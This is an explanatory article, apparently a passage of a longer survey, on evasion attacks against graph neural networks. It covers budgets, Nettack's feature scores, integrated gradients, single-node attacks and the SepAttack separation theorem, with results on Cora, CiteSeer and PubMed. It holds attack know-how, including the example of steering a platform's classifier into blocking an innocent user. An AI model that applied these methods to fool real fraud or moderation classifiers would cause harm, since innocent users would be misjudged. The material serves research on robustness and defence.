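# Evasion attacks on graph neural networks: changing node features, changing edges and inserting fake nodes

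## Graph neural networks and what an attacker may change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers, customers who send each other money, or accounts that follow other accounts. Each item is a node. A common task is node classification, in which people have labelled a few nodes by hand and the model predicts labels for the rest. It combines each node's own description with the descriptions of the nodes around it. This usually helps because linked items tend to be alike, a tendency called homophily. For example, a paper about databases mostly cites other papers about databases. Some networks have the opposite tendency, heterophily.

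Dependence on neighbours also gives an adversary more ways to attack. To make the model mislabel a node, an adversary can change that node's features, add or remove edges, or create fake nodes and connect them to real ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li et al., 2020) sorts attacks by these three kinds of change. An evasion attack is one made after training has ended, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on GNNs and introduced the Nettack algorithm. Most later work uses that paper's definitions.

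### A citation network as two matrices

A collection of N scientific papers can be treated as a graph in which each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with $A_{uv} = 1$ if either of papers u and v cites the other and 0 otherwise. Citation direction is ignored, so A is symmetric. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column for each of D vocabulary words, with a 1 where the word occurs in the paper. The model receives only A and X, so an attacker who does not change the model's weights can only alter entries in these two matrices or insert fake nodes, which adds rows to both and columns to A.

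Four citation graphs recur in the experiments. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) gives the sizes of the three older ones, and *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) describes the fourth.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features of each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 words, present or absent |
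| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 words, present or absent |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 words, with continuous weights |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 numbers, the average of the paper's word embeddings |

Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. Zügner and colleagues used Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, removed duplicate papers from Cora and replaced its 1,433 binary word features with 302 continuous ones. Results reported on Cora may therefore involve quite different features, which matters when an attacker edits them.

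### The graph convolutional network and its two-hop reach

Most attacks take aim at the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced. With two layers, its whole computation fits on one line:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features count along with its neighbours'. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees after that addition. Multiplying by its inverse square root on both sides gives the edge between u and v the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the original degrees. If a paper has three neighbours, a neighbour with no other links gets the weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$, about seven times the weight of a neighbour with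 99 links, which gets $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 0.05$.

The product $\hat{A}X$ replaces each node's features with a weighted mixture of its own and its neighbours'. The matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns the mixture into a shorter vector, and ReLU sets that vector's negative entries to zero. The second layer mixes these vectors in the same way, and $W^{(1)}$ turns each result into one score per class. Softmax rescales the scores into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the predicted probability that node v belongs to class c. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to make the correct classes of the labelled nodes as probable as possible.

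Since the second layer mixes vectors that are already mixtures, a node's output also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. This is easiest to see without the ReLU, because the two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W and the class scores become $\hat{A}^2 X W$. The entry of $\hat{A}^2$ for nodes v and u is zero unless a path of at most two steps joins them, so the features of any paper three or more citations away have no effect on v's scores. Changing an edge can affect v from slightly further away, because an edge from a two-hop node to a paper further out changes the two-hop node's degree, and with it that node's weight in v's mixture.

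A model with k layers reaches k hops in the same way. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, still describe two layers as the most common choice because deeper GCNs tend to over-smooth, meaning that after many rounds of averaging, the nodes' vectors become too similar to tell apart.

Hu and colleagues measured how much edges contribute on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph. An ordinary neural network that used only each paper's own features labelled 55.5% of the test papers correctly, while a GCN, which also used the citations, labelled 71.7% correctly. The gain of about sixteen points comes from the citations, so an attacker who can rewire them can alter the information that produced it.

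### The attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker wants to flip the prediction for one node, the target. The usual measure of success is the classification margin, which Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, define as the model's score for the correct class y minus its highest score for any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y}\, g(v)_c$$

If a GCN gives a paper the probabilities 0.6 for the correct class, 0.3 for another and 0.1 for a third, the margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. When the margin is negative, the model misclassifies the node. Zügner and colleagues instead compute their attack on differences of log-probabilities. These have the same sign, and they equal the differences between the raw scores, so the softmax drops out.

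The attacker may not hand in just any graph. The perturbation space $\mathcal{P}(G)$ is the set of altered graphs that the attacker is allowed to produce from the clean graph G, and the attack is a search through that set for the graph with the lowest margin:

$$\min_{G' \in \mathcal{P}(G)} M_v(G') \quad \text{with the model's weights fixed}$$

Evasion attacks leave the trained model's weights fixed, whereas poisoning attacks change the data on which the model is then trained. Jin and colleagues write both as one problem, in which the weights minimise the training loss on the clean graph for evasion and on the altered graph for poisoning. The search is harder for poisoning because the attacker must retrain the model on each candidate graph to tell how good it is.

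What goes into the perturbation space? Zügner and colleagues limit the number of changes with a budget Δ:

$$\sum_u \sum_i \left|X_{ui} - X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta$$

The left-hand sum counts the words that the attacker switched on or off, over all papers u and words i. The right-hand sum counts the edges added or deleted, with u < v so that each undirected edge counts once. Deleting one word from an abstract and adding two citations therefore counts as three changes. Giving words and citations equal weight is convenient but rather arbitrary, since nothing suggests that a false citation is as easy to make or as hard to notice as a changed word. In most of their experiments, Zügner and colleagues set Δ to the target's degree plus two, because they had observed that the predicted class of a well-connected node is harder to change. They also restrict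 the allowed changes with tests on the degree distribution and on which words occur together.

In Cora, an attacker could flip the edge between any of 3,665,278 pairs of papers or change any of 3,880,564 feature entries. A budget of just two edge flips allows nearly seven trillion altered graphs, too many to try one by one, so much of the research consists of ways to search. Many of these graphs are useless to the attacker. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) search with a genetic algorithm in *EvA*. They point out that flipping edges outside the reach of the nodes under attack wastes budget, and their attack improves noticeably when it never proposes such flips.

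Budgets can also be set in other ways. For features with continuous values, Mafi and colleagues limit the overall size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, instead of the number of changes. When an attack targets many nodes at once, the budget is often a percentage of all edges in the graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this is far too generous. On Cora-ML, 5% amounts to 798 changes, while the average node has a degree of 5.68, so an attacker could concentrate the changes and replace whole neighbourhoods. They add a local budget, which limits the changes at each node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also use a local budget, which may, for example, let an attack raise a node's degree by no more than half.

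Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, limit both the number of edges the attacker may change and the distance a new edge may span, because in a friendship network it looks suspicious to gain many friends quickly or to befriend someone with whom one shares no friends. They explain that such limits are meant to ensure that an attack fools the classifier without changing the node's true class. A small budget is a proxy for that condition when nobody can check it directly.

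### Which nodes the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows

Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which are the nodes an adversary can manipulate. Only attacker nodes' features may change, and an edge may change only if at least one of its ends is an attacker node. In a direct attack the target is the attacker node, while in an influencer attack the adversary manipulates only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might use hijacked accounts to make the model misjudge an account that the fraudster does not control. Influencer attacks are possible only because of the mixing step, since a classifier that processed each node alone would give the same output for the target whatever changed elsewhere. They need more changes than direct attacks for the same effect. Read literally, the edge rule also lets a hijacked neighbour cut its own link to the target,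 so the two types are less distinct than their names suggest.

Attacks also differ in how much the adversary knows about the victim model. A white-box adversary knows everything, including the weights. A grey-box adversary has the training data and labels but not the model. A black-box adversary sees at most the model's outputs. Dai and colleagues divide the black-box case by whether the model returns confidence scores or only labels, and by whether the adversary may query the nodes under attack.

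Authors use these terms differently. Zheng and colleagues call their benchmark black-box, although their attackers have the graph and the training labels and can query the model a limited number of times. Jin and colleagues would call an attacker with training labels grey-box. When comparing papers, it is safer to go by what the attacker has access to than by the term used.

A grey-box attacker can't see the victim model, so they usually train a surrogate model on the same data and attack that with full knowledge, in the hope that the altered graph also fools the victim. Zügner and colleagues use the linearised GCN from above, $\hat{A}^2XW$, as their surrogate. They also tested attackers who knew only part of the graph, by giving Nettack a subgraph of papers close to the target and copying its changes into the full Cora graph. Direct attacks did significant harm with only 10% of the graph,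 whereas influencer attacks needed about 75%. The victim was trained on the altered graph, so these figures are for poisoning.

Some methods need no surrogate. The genetic algorithm of Akhondzadeh and colleagues ranks candidate graphs using only the target model's predictions.

### Whether attacks at test time make sense

Evasion assumes that the graph is altered after the model has been trained. This assumption fits the standard citation graphs poorly. Kipf and Welling train on only 20 labels per class, but on the feature vectors and edges of all papers, including the test papers. This is transductive learning, in which the nodes to be classified are present during training without their labels. Zügner and colleagues concluded that fixed-weight attacks "are not realistic" in this setting, because anyone classifying nodes in a changed graph would train on that graph. They defined their main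 problem as poisoning and treated evasion as a simpler variant. In the same year, Dai and colleagues attacked an already trained classifier on transductive data without raising this objection.

Gosch and colleagues proved that any GNN can be made perfectly robust by the usual measure if it is given a memory that stores the clean training graph. At test time, the modified model ignores the graph it receives and uses the stored one, so its accuracy on clean data is unchanged and no attack affects it. It is still worthless as a defence, because it could not classify new nodes. The proof requires the test nodes to be known in advance, so it does not apply in the inductive setting, where they first appear after training.

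Gosch and colleagues produced a real model that came close to cheating in this way. They took a GNN that learns how much weight to give to each hop and trained it on attacked versions of Cora. As targets for the unlabelled nodes, they used pseudo-labels, the predictions of an earlier model on the clean graph. The trained model's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the edges and reproduce the pseudo-label that went with each node's features. Gosch and colleagues also found that the robustness gains reported in earlier work on adversarial training came mostly from the pseudo-labels.

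Zheng and colleagues point out a problem with switching to poisoning, as Zügner and colleagues did. If the defenders still have the clean graph, they can train on that. If they do not, they have nothing to compare the altered graph with, and it is unclear what it means for the changes to go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues argue that the most common real case is evasion, where the attacker faces a deployed model whose weights are fixed. They hide the validation and test nodes during training so that defenders cannot memorise them. They contrast this with the KDD Cup 2020, a competition in which attackers added fake nodes to an academic citation graph. The test nodes were available during training, so defenders could memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the fake ones.

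Akhondzadeh and colleagues also train on part of the graph and test on the whole. The ogbn-arxiv graph suits this arrangement well because Hu and colleagues split it by date, with papers published up to 2017 for training and papers from 2019 onwards for testing. This resembles an attack on a working system, where the model already exists and new papers arrive later.

Ngo and colleagues still use the older transductive setting in a benchmark of over 453,000 experiments, and report evasion and poisoning side by side. On Cora, with a single change per target, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of targets when the weights stayed fixed (evasion) and 33.5% after retraining on the altered graph (poisoning). On CiteSeer the figures were 28.1% and 36.4%. Retraining did not undo the damage, but some of the extra failures may have little to do with the attack. Ngo and colleagues deliberately include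 borderline nodes among their targets, and a newly trained model will get some of these wrong anyway.

The memorisation argument probably weakens claims about defences more than claims about attacks. An ordinary GCN cannot fall back on a stored copy of the clean graph, so a flipped prediction on Cora reveals something about its weights. If the test nodes were visible during training, a defence that looks strong on Cora may do so because it memorised the clean graph.

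### A toy graph

The three kinds of change are easier to compare in a model small enough to compute by hand. The model has two classes, A and B, and four words. Words 1 and 2 have weight +1 and count towards class A, while words 3 and 4 have weight −1 and count towards class B. A node's own score is the sum of the weights of its words. The model averages this score over the node and its neighbours, and a positive average means class A. The average is class A's lead over class B, so it is the margin for a node whose correct class is A.

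| Node | Words (1, 2, 3, 4) | Own score | Linked to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | – |
| n1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | yes |
| n2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | yes |
| n3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | yes |
| d | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | no |

The target belongs to class A, and its clean margin is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 1}{4} = +0.5$$

The neighbour n3 already pulls the average toward the wrong class, like a cited paper from another field. The node d is far away in the graph and does not yet affect the target. To flip the prediction, an attacker has to push the average below zero. Dividing by the number of nodes doesn't change the sign, so the attacker has to make the sum of the scores, currently 2, negative.

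Unlike a two-layer GCN, the toy model has only one layer, uses plain averages instead of weights that depend on degree, and has no ReLU. Because it has one layer, an influencer attack on it must go through n1, n2 or n3, whereas in a two-layer GCN the attack could also go through their neighbours.

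## Changing node features

An attacker who changes features edits only entries of the matrix X and leaves the edges alone. In a citation graph, this means adding or deleting words in the abstract of the target paper or of papers close to it. Feature changes are the easiest kind to analyse because X appears only once in the GCN's formula. An edge change alters $\hat{A}$, which appears once per layer, and also changes the node degrees used to compute it.

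### Counting flips and measuring size

With binary features, the natural limit is a number of flips, as in the budget Δ of Zügner and colleagues. A count works poorly for continuous features such as PubMed's word weights, because the attacker could change one entry by an enormous amount. Attacks on continuous features therefore limit the size of the changes. Mafi and colleagues, for example, limit the sum of squared changes, a measure based on the Frobenius norm. On binary features the two kinds of limit agree, because each flip changes an entry by exactly 1, so the sum of squares equals the number of flips.

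In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) limit how much any single entry can change, but argue that this is not enough. An attacker could still slightly raise the weight of nearly every word, and a social media post that used so much of the vocabulary would be easy to spot. They therefore also limit the share of entries that may change. For binary features, they keep the number of flips below the average number of words per node. Replacing a word takes two flips, so the attacker could still replace almost half the words in an average abstract.

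They also point out that some feature changes correspond to no possible text. If the features record which words occur, an attacker can flip one by editing the text. If the features are averages of word embeddings, as in ogbn-arxiv, there may be no set of words that produces the altered vector.

### Nettack's feature score

Nettack attacks the linearised GCN, whose class scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$. Let v be the target, $c_{\text{old}}$ its current class and c the strongest rival class. The rival's lead over the current class is a plain sum over all nodes u and words i:

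$$[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc_{\text{old}}} = \sum_u \sum_i [\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\, X_{ui}\, \left(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

Every entry of X contributes its own term, and no term depends on any other entry. Flipping $X_{ui}$ from 0 to 1 therefore adds exactly

$$\Upsilon_{ui} = [\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,\left(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

to the rival's lead, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts the same amount. The first factor measures how much of node u's features reaches the target. The second measures how much more word i counts for the rival class than for the current one. Where $\Upsilon_{ui}$ is positive the attacker wants to add the word, and where it is negative the attacker wants to delete it. Nettack picks the largest absolute value among the flips that are possible, since nobody can add a word that is already there.

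The first factor explains why direct attacks need fewer changes. Suppose every node has three neighbours and the graph has no short cycles. Each entry of $\hat{A}$ along an edge or self-loop is then 1/4, and $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$ is 1/16 times the number of two-step walks from v to u. Four such walks lead from the target back to itself, two to any given neighbour, and one to any given node two hops away. The weights are therefore 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so a flip at the target does as much as two flips at a neighbour. With nine neighbours per node, the weights are 1/10, 1/50 and 1/100, and a flip at the target does as much as five at a neighbour.

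The separate terms also make the search easy. For a given rival class, the best Δ flips are the Δ individually most useful ones, so trying each rival class in turn gives the best possible feature attack on the surrogate. Nettack simplifies this slightly by choosing one flip at a time against whichever rival currently leads, which could miss a class that starts further behind but responds more strongly to the available words.

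In the toy graph, the averaging weight is 1/4 for the target and for each of its three neighbours, and every word has weight +1 or −1. Each useful flip therefore lowers the margin by 0.25. The clean margin is 0.5, so an attacker needs three flips:

| Change at the target | Target's own score | Sum of the four scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| delete word 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |
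| then add word 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| then add word 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 |

The attacker could make the same three edits at n1, or the equivalent ones at n2, with the same result. At n3, the only useful flip is adding word 4, because n3 already contains word 3 and has neither of the words that count towards class A. Edits at d have no effect. After the direct attack, the target has exactly the same words as d, so the target may no longer belong to class A.

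### Plain gradients and integrated gradients

Nettack's score is exact because the surrogate has no ReLU. In the real network, a word's effect depends on which hidden units are active, and attackers often estimate it with the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an entry changes slightly, but a binary feature can only switch between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ReLU(x). The computed gradient at x = 0 is 0, so changing x appears to have no effect, but changing it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.

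Their remedy is integrated gradients, a method that other researchers had developed to explain the predictions of image classifiers. It adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Wu and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over a few points on the path, using more points when the target has a small margin. The baseline is an all-zero matrix for deletions and an all-one matrix for additions. They then flip the features or edges with the best scores. If only one entry moved from 0 to 1, the integral would equal the exact effect of that flip. Moving all entries together saves a great deal of computation but makes each score an approximation.

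Wu and colleagues present the integrated-gradients attack as much more efficient than a greedy search that makes one change at a time, but Mafi and colleagues found it much slower than Nettack, a greedy method, in feature attacks. With three points on the path, integrated gradients took 154 seconds per target on Cora, while Nettack took 0.35 seconds. Differences in implementation may explain some of the gap. Integrated gradients also flipped fewer targets, so its more faithful treatment of ReLU gave it no advantage in this comparison.

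### Nettack's co-occurrence test

A limit on the number of flips still lets an attacker add absurd words. Zügner and colleagues considered preserving how often each word occurs overall, but rejected that because a single strange combination of words would hardly change the totals. They test combinations instead. They build a second graph in which each node is a word and an edge joins two words if some paper in the clean data contains both. Let $S_u$ be the words originally in paper u, $d_j$ the number of words that occur together with word j, and $E_{ij}$ equal to 1 if words i and j occur together and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add word i to paper u only when

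$$\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} \;>\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}$$

The left-hand side, divided by the number of words in the paper, is the probability that a random walker starting at one of those words reaches word i in one step. The left-hand side is greatest when word i has occurred together with every word in the paper, and the threshold on the right is half of that maximum.

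Suppose a paper contains three words, which occur together with 10, 20 and 100 other words respectively. The maximum score is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.16 and the threshold is 0.08. A new word passes with a score of 0.1 if it has occurred with only the first word, but fails with 0.06 if it has occurred with only the second and third. Specific words count for more than common ones, which occur with almost everything and are therefore weak evidence of what belongs in the paper.

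Zügner and colleagues ran the attack on Cora-ML with and without these restrictions and listed the ten words it changed most often in each class. Those ten account for roughly half of all changes. The table gives the first four, with the number of times each word originally occurred in the class.

| Class of the paper | Words changed with the restrictions | Words changed without them |
|---|---|---|
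| Neural networks | probabilistic (25), probability (38), bayesian (28), inference (27) | efforts (2), david (0), averages (2), accomplished (3) |
| Theory | driven (3), increase (8), heuristic (4), approach (56) | designer (0), assist (0), disjunctive (7), interface (1) |
| Probabilistic models | difference (2), solve (3), previously (12), control (16) | calls (1), chemical (0), unseen (1), corporation (3) |

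A reader would probably notice "david" or "chemical" in these abstracts sooner than "bayesian" or "control". But the test doesn't guarantee a word is common in its class, and "difference" and "driven" appear in the full lists of both versions. The words permitted for neural-network papers come largely from a neighbouring field's vocabulary, which is presumably why they work.

The test has gaps. Deletions always pass, because they create no new combinations. Two words count as connected if they appear together in just one paper. Nettack also compares each added word only with the paper's original words, so it can add two words that have never occurred together. This saves time, because Nettack can work out the permitted words once at the start. The attack still succeeded on the surrogate under the restrictions.

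### Words against edges

Zügner and colleagues compared versions of Nettack that could change only features, only edges, or both. On Cora, edge changes moved the surrogate model's scores more than the same number of feature changes. The version that could change both did best and needed around three changes to flip a prediction. Wu and colleagues found that feature-only changes "generally fail to change the predicted class of the target node", both with Nettack and with gradient-based attacks. When they let Nettack change both features (words) and edges around one Cora-ML paper with three links, it deleted one edge, added two and changed no words.

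This may be because flipping a feature changes only one term of the sum in the score $\Upsilon_{ui}$, whereas adding an edge brings in all the words of another paper at once.

Results from poisoning raise the question of how much each change should count towards the attacker's limit. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced an attack, often called Metattack, that estimates how each change to the graph would affect a model trained on it afterwards. The attack could make a number of changes equal to 10% of CiteSeer's edges. A GCN misclassified 28.5% of the unlabelled papers when trained on the clean graph, 38.6% when the attack changed only edges, and 37.2% when it could also flip words. A second type of GNN also made more errors under the edge-only attack, 35.3% compared with 34.2%.

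The differences are small, and for the GCN they lie within the margin of error. Still, an attacker with more options should never do worse if the search is exact, so the estimates probably overrated some word flips. Zügner and Günnemann attribute the result to counting both kinds of change equally, although they expect an edge change to have the stronger effect, and they suggest weighting the two differently. The right weights depend on the attacker. Authors can freely reword their own abstracts, but they cannot make other people cite them. Edges are stronger per change, so someone who can make fifty word changes as easily as one edge change might reasonably prefer words.

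### Editing one other node

Finkelshtein and colleagues study an attacker who controls a single node and wants another node misclassified. In their example, a malicious account on a social network publishes an odd but harmless-looking post, and the platform's GNN then blocks an innocent user. The attacker can compute gradients, either on the model or on a surrogate trained on its outputs.

On binary features, the attack computes the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the attacker node's features and flips the most promising feature it hasn't already flipped. It repeats this until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. On continuous features, it takes small steps along the gradient. After each step, it cuts back any entry that has changed too much and keeps only the largest changes.

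The table shows the percentage of test nodes that the model still classified correctly when each was attacked in this way. The Twitter graph is a network of users, and the task is to identify hateful accounts.

| Node whose features change | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| random node within the model's reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
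| node at least two hops away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| two random nodes | 67.8 | 42.2 | 69.9 | 84.8 |
| node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| the target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

Changing the features of a random node lowers accuracy by from about 4 points on Twitter and PubMed to 21 on CiteSeer. Choosing the node deliberately does considerably more damage. The simplest rule, picking the neighbour with the fewest links, beat the gradient-based choice on all three citation graphs and requires no knowledge of the model. This result fits the GCN's weighting, which gives neighbours with few links more influence.

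In the Twitter column, editing the target did much less harm than editing a well-chosen other node. $\hat{A}^2$ allows this when the target has many links. For example, a target could have 99 neighbours, no two of them linked to each other, where one neighbour has no links except to the target and the other 98 have 99 links each. A word at the neighbour with one link then reaches the target with weight 0.036, compared with 0.015 for one of the target's own words. Something similar may have happened on Twitter, although the results there also varied by about ten points between runs.

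### The separation theorem

Mafi and colleagues consider an attacker who can edit the features of every node and wants to move the class scores of the whole graph as far as possible. Without ReLU, a change $\Delta X$ to the features of an L-layer GCN moves the scores by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where W is the product of the layers' weight matrices. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \left\|\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma$$

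The norm in the objective is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The budget γ limits the sum of squared changes. On a binary graph, any set of γ flips satisfies this limit, but so do many fractional changes that a real attacker could not make.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\Delta X^{\star} = \sqrt{\gamma}\; s\, w_1^{\top}, \qquad s_u = \frac{\sqrt{d_u + 1}}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_k+1)}}$$

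Here $w_1$ is the top eigenvector of $WW^{\top}$, the combination of features to which the class scores are most sensitive. The matrix $\Delta X^{\star}$ has rank one, so every node receives the same pattern of feature changes, scaled by $s_u$. The scale depends only on the graph, and the pattern depends only on the model's weights, which Mafi and colleagues call the separation principle.

The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. In a connected, undirected graph, $\hat{A}^L$ has norm 1, $\Delta X$ has norm at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and W has norm $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. The squared objective therefore cannot exceed $\gamma\lambda_1$, and $\Delta X^\star$ reaches this bound.

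The square root of the degree comes from the way a GCN averages. Each row of A + I adds up to the node's degree plus one, so

$$\hat{A}\,\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{D}\,\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. A pattern of changes proportional to $\sqrt{d_u+1}$ passes through a layer of averaging without shrinking, and passes through ten layers just as well. Averaging weakens every pattern that departs from it. A paper with 99 links therefore receives a change five times as large as a paper with three links (10 against 2), which uses up 25 times as much of the budget.

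In the toy model, the pattern would be $w_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1)/2$, because class A's lead depends on only one weight per word. An attacker would reverse the sign to push the graph towards class B, lowering words 1 and 2 and raising words 3 and 4 at every node.

### SepAttack on single targets

Mafi and colleagues also adapt SepAttack, the attack they derive from the theorem, to a single target. This version replaces the degree pattern s with the target's column of $\hat{A}^L$, restricted to the attacker nodes, and replaces $w_1$ with the difference between the weights of the rival class and the correct class. On graphs with binary features, it ranks feature entries by the product of these two factors and flips the highest-ranked ones available. They tested it on a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, using 40 correctly classified papers per graph as targets. The figures are the percentages of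 targets that became misclassified.

| Attack | Cora, 1 word | Cora, 5 words | CiteSeer, 1 word | CiteSeer, 5 words | Time per target on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack, direct | 13.0 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 5 ms |
| SepAttack, influencer | 9.5 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 6 ms |
| Nettack, direct | 8.0 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 352 ms |
| Nettack, influencer | 6.0 | 16.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 407 ms |
| Integrated gradients, direct | 3.5 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 154 s |

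SepAttack was about 70 times as fast as Nettack on Cora and about 35 times as fast on CiteSeer, and it flipped more targets at every budget. For a two-layer GCN and a given rival class, the product of SepAttack's two factors is Nettack's $\Upsilon_{ui}$ up to a constant, so both attacks should rank the words in the same order. SepAttack's higher success rate must therefore come from other differences. It uses the victim's own weights, whereas Nettack normally relies on a surrogate. It also has no co-occurrence test, and it tries both signs of its pattern and keeps the better one. Much of the speedup is probably due to the implementation, since Nettack's feature score also takes little compute.

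The low success rates matter more than the ranking. Even with five flips in the target's own abstract, the best attack failed on 77% of the Cora papers and 80% of the CiteSeer papers. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, Nettack succeeded on 29.6% of its Cora targets with one change per target, a higher rate than any of these feature attacks reached with five words. Ngo and colleagues chose their targets differently, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with what Wu and colleagues had reported about features.

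### SepAttack on whole graphs

For attacks on all nodes together, Mafi and colleagues replaced each factor of the solution with a random vector to test whether both matter. The next table gives accuracy at a Frobenius norm budget of 10, which is the norm of the change made by flipping 100 words in a graph with binary features.

| Graph | Clean | Both as in the theorem | Best pattern, random allocation | Random pattern, best allocation to nodes |
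|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (binary) | 82.6 | 65.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| CiteSeer (binary) | 74.6 | 62.1 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| Cora-ML (continuous) | 85.5 | 28.1 | 74.3 | 85.4 |
| PubMed (continuous) | 86.1 | 42.4 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

The attack had no effect with a random feature pattern. With a random allocation across nodes, it still had some effect on the continuous graphs but almost none on the binary ones. The random allocation probably overstates the importance of degrees, because a random vector has both positive and negative entries, and opposite changes at neighbouring nodes cancel when the GCN averages them. Weighting by degree added 3 to 10 points of misclassification over a fairer baseline, which gives every node a change of the same size and sign.

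The theorem also implies that an attack built for one GNN should work on another to the extent that both react to the same feature pattern, because the allocation depends only on the graph. Mafi and colleagues built attacks on a GCN and applied them unchanged to four other GNN designs. On Cora-ML and PubMed, which have continuous features, the other models lost 97% to 104% as much accuracy as the GCN. On Cora and CiteSeer, which have binary features, they lost only 20% to 73% as much. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the dominant patterns of models trained on binary features. But ordinary gradient attacks transferred just as well on the continuous graphs and better on the binary ones, so good transfer is not unique to SepAttack.

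Gradient attacks were often stronger, too. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps along the gradient and scales the result back whenever it exceeds the budget. With 40 steps and the same budget, it cost the GCN more accuracy than SepAttack on all four graphs:

| Accuracy lost, in points | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 17.2 | 12.5 | 57.4 | 43.7 |
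| PGD, 40 steps | 23.0 | 24.1 | 76.2 | 64.1 |

SepAttack did come out ahead on three small heterophilous graphs of university web pages, by 6.5 to 11.9 points on average, and its results varied less between runs. The GCN already mislabelled between 38% and 60% of these pages without any attack.

### What the linear relaxation leaves out

The theorem's optimal solution, $\Delta X^\star$, loses to PGD, a general-purpose method, so it must be optimal for a somewhat different problem. One difference is that $\Delta X^\star$ maximises the size of the change in scores, while an attacker wants wrong labels. $\Delta X^\star$ moves every node's scores in the same direction, so nodes that already belong to the favoured class stay correctly classified. PGD can push different nodes towards different classes.

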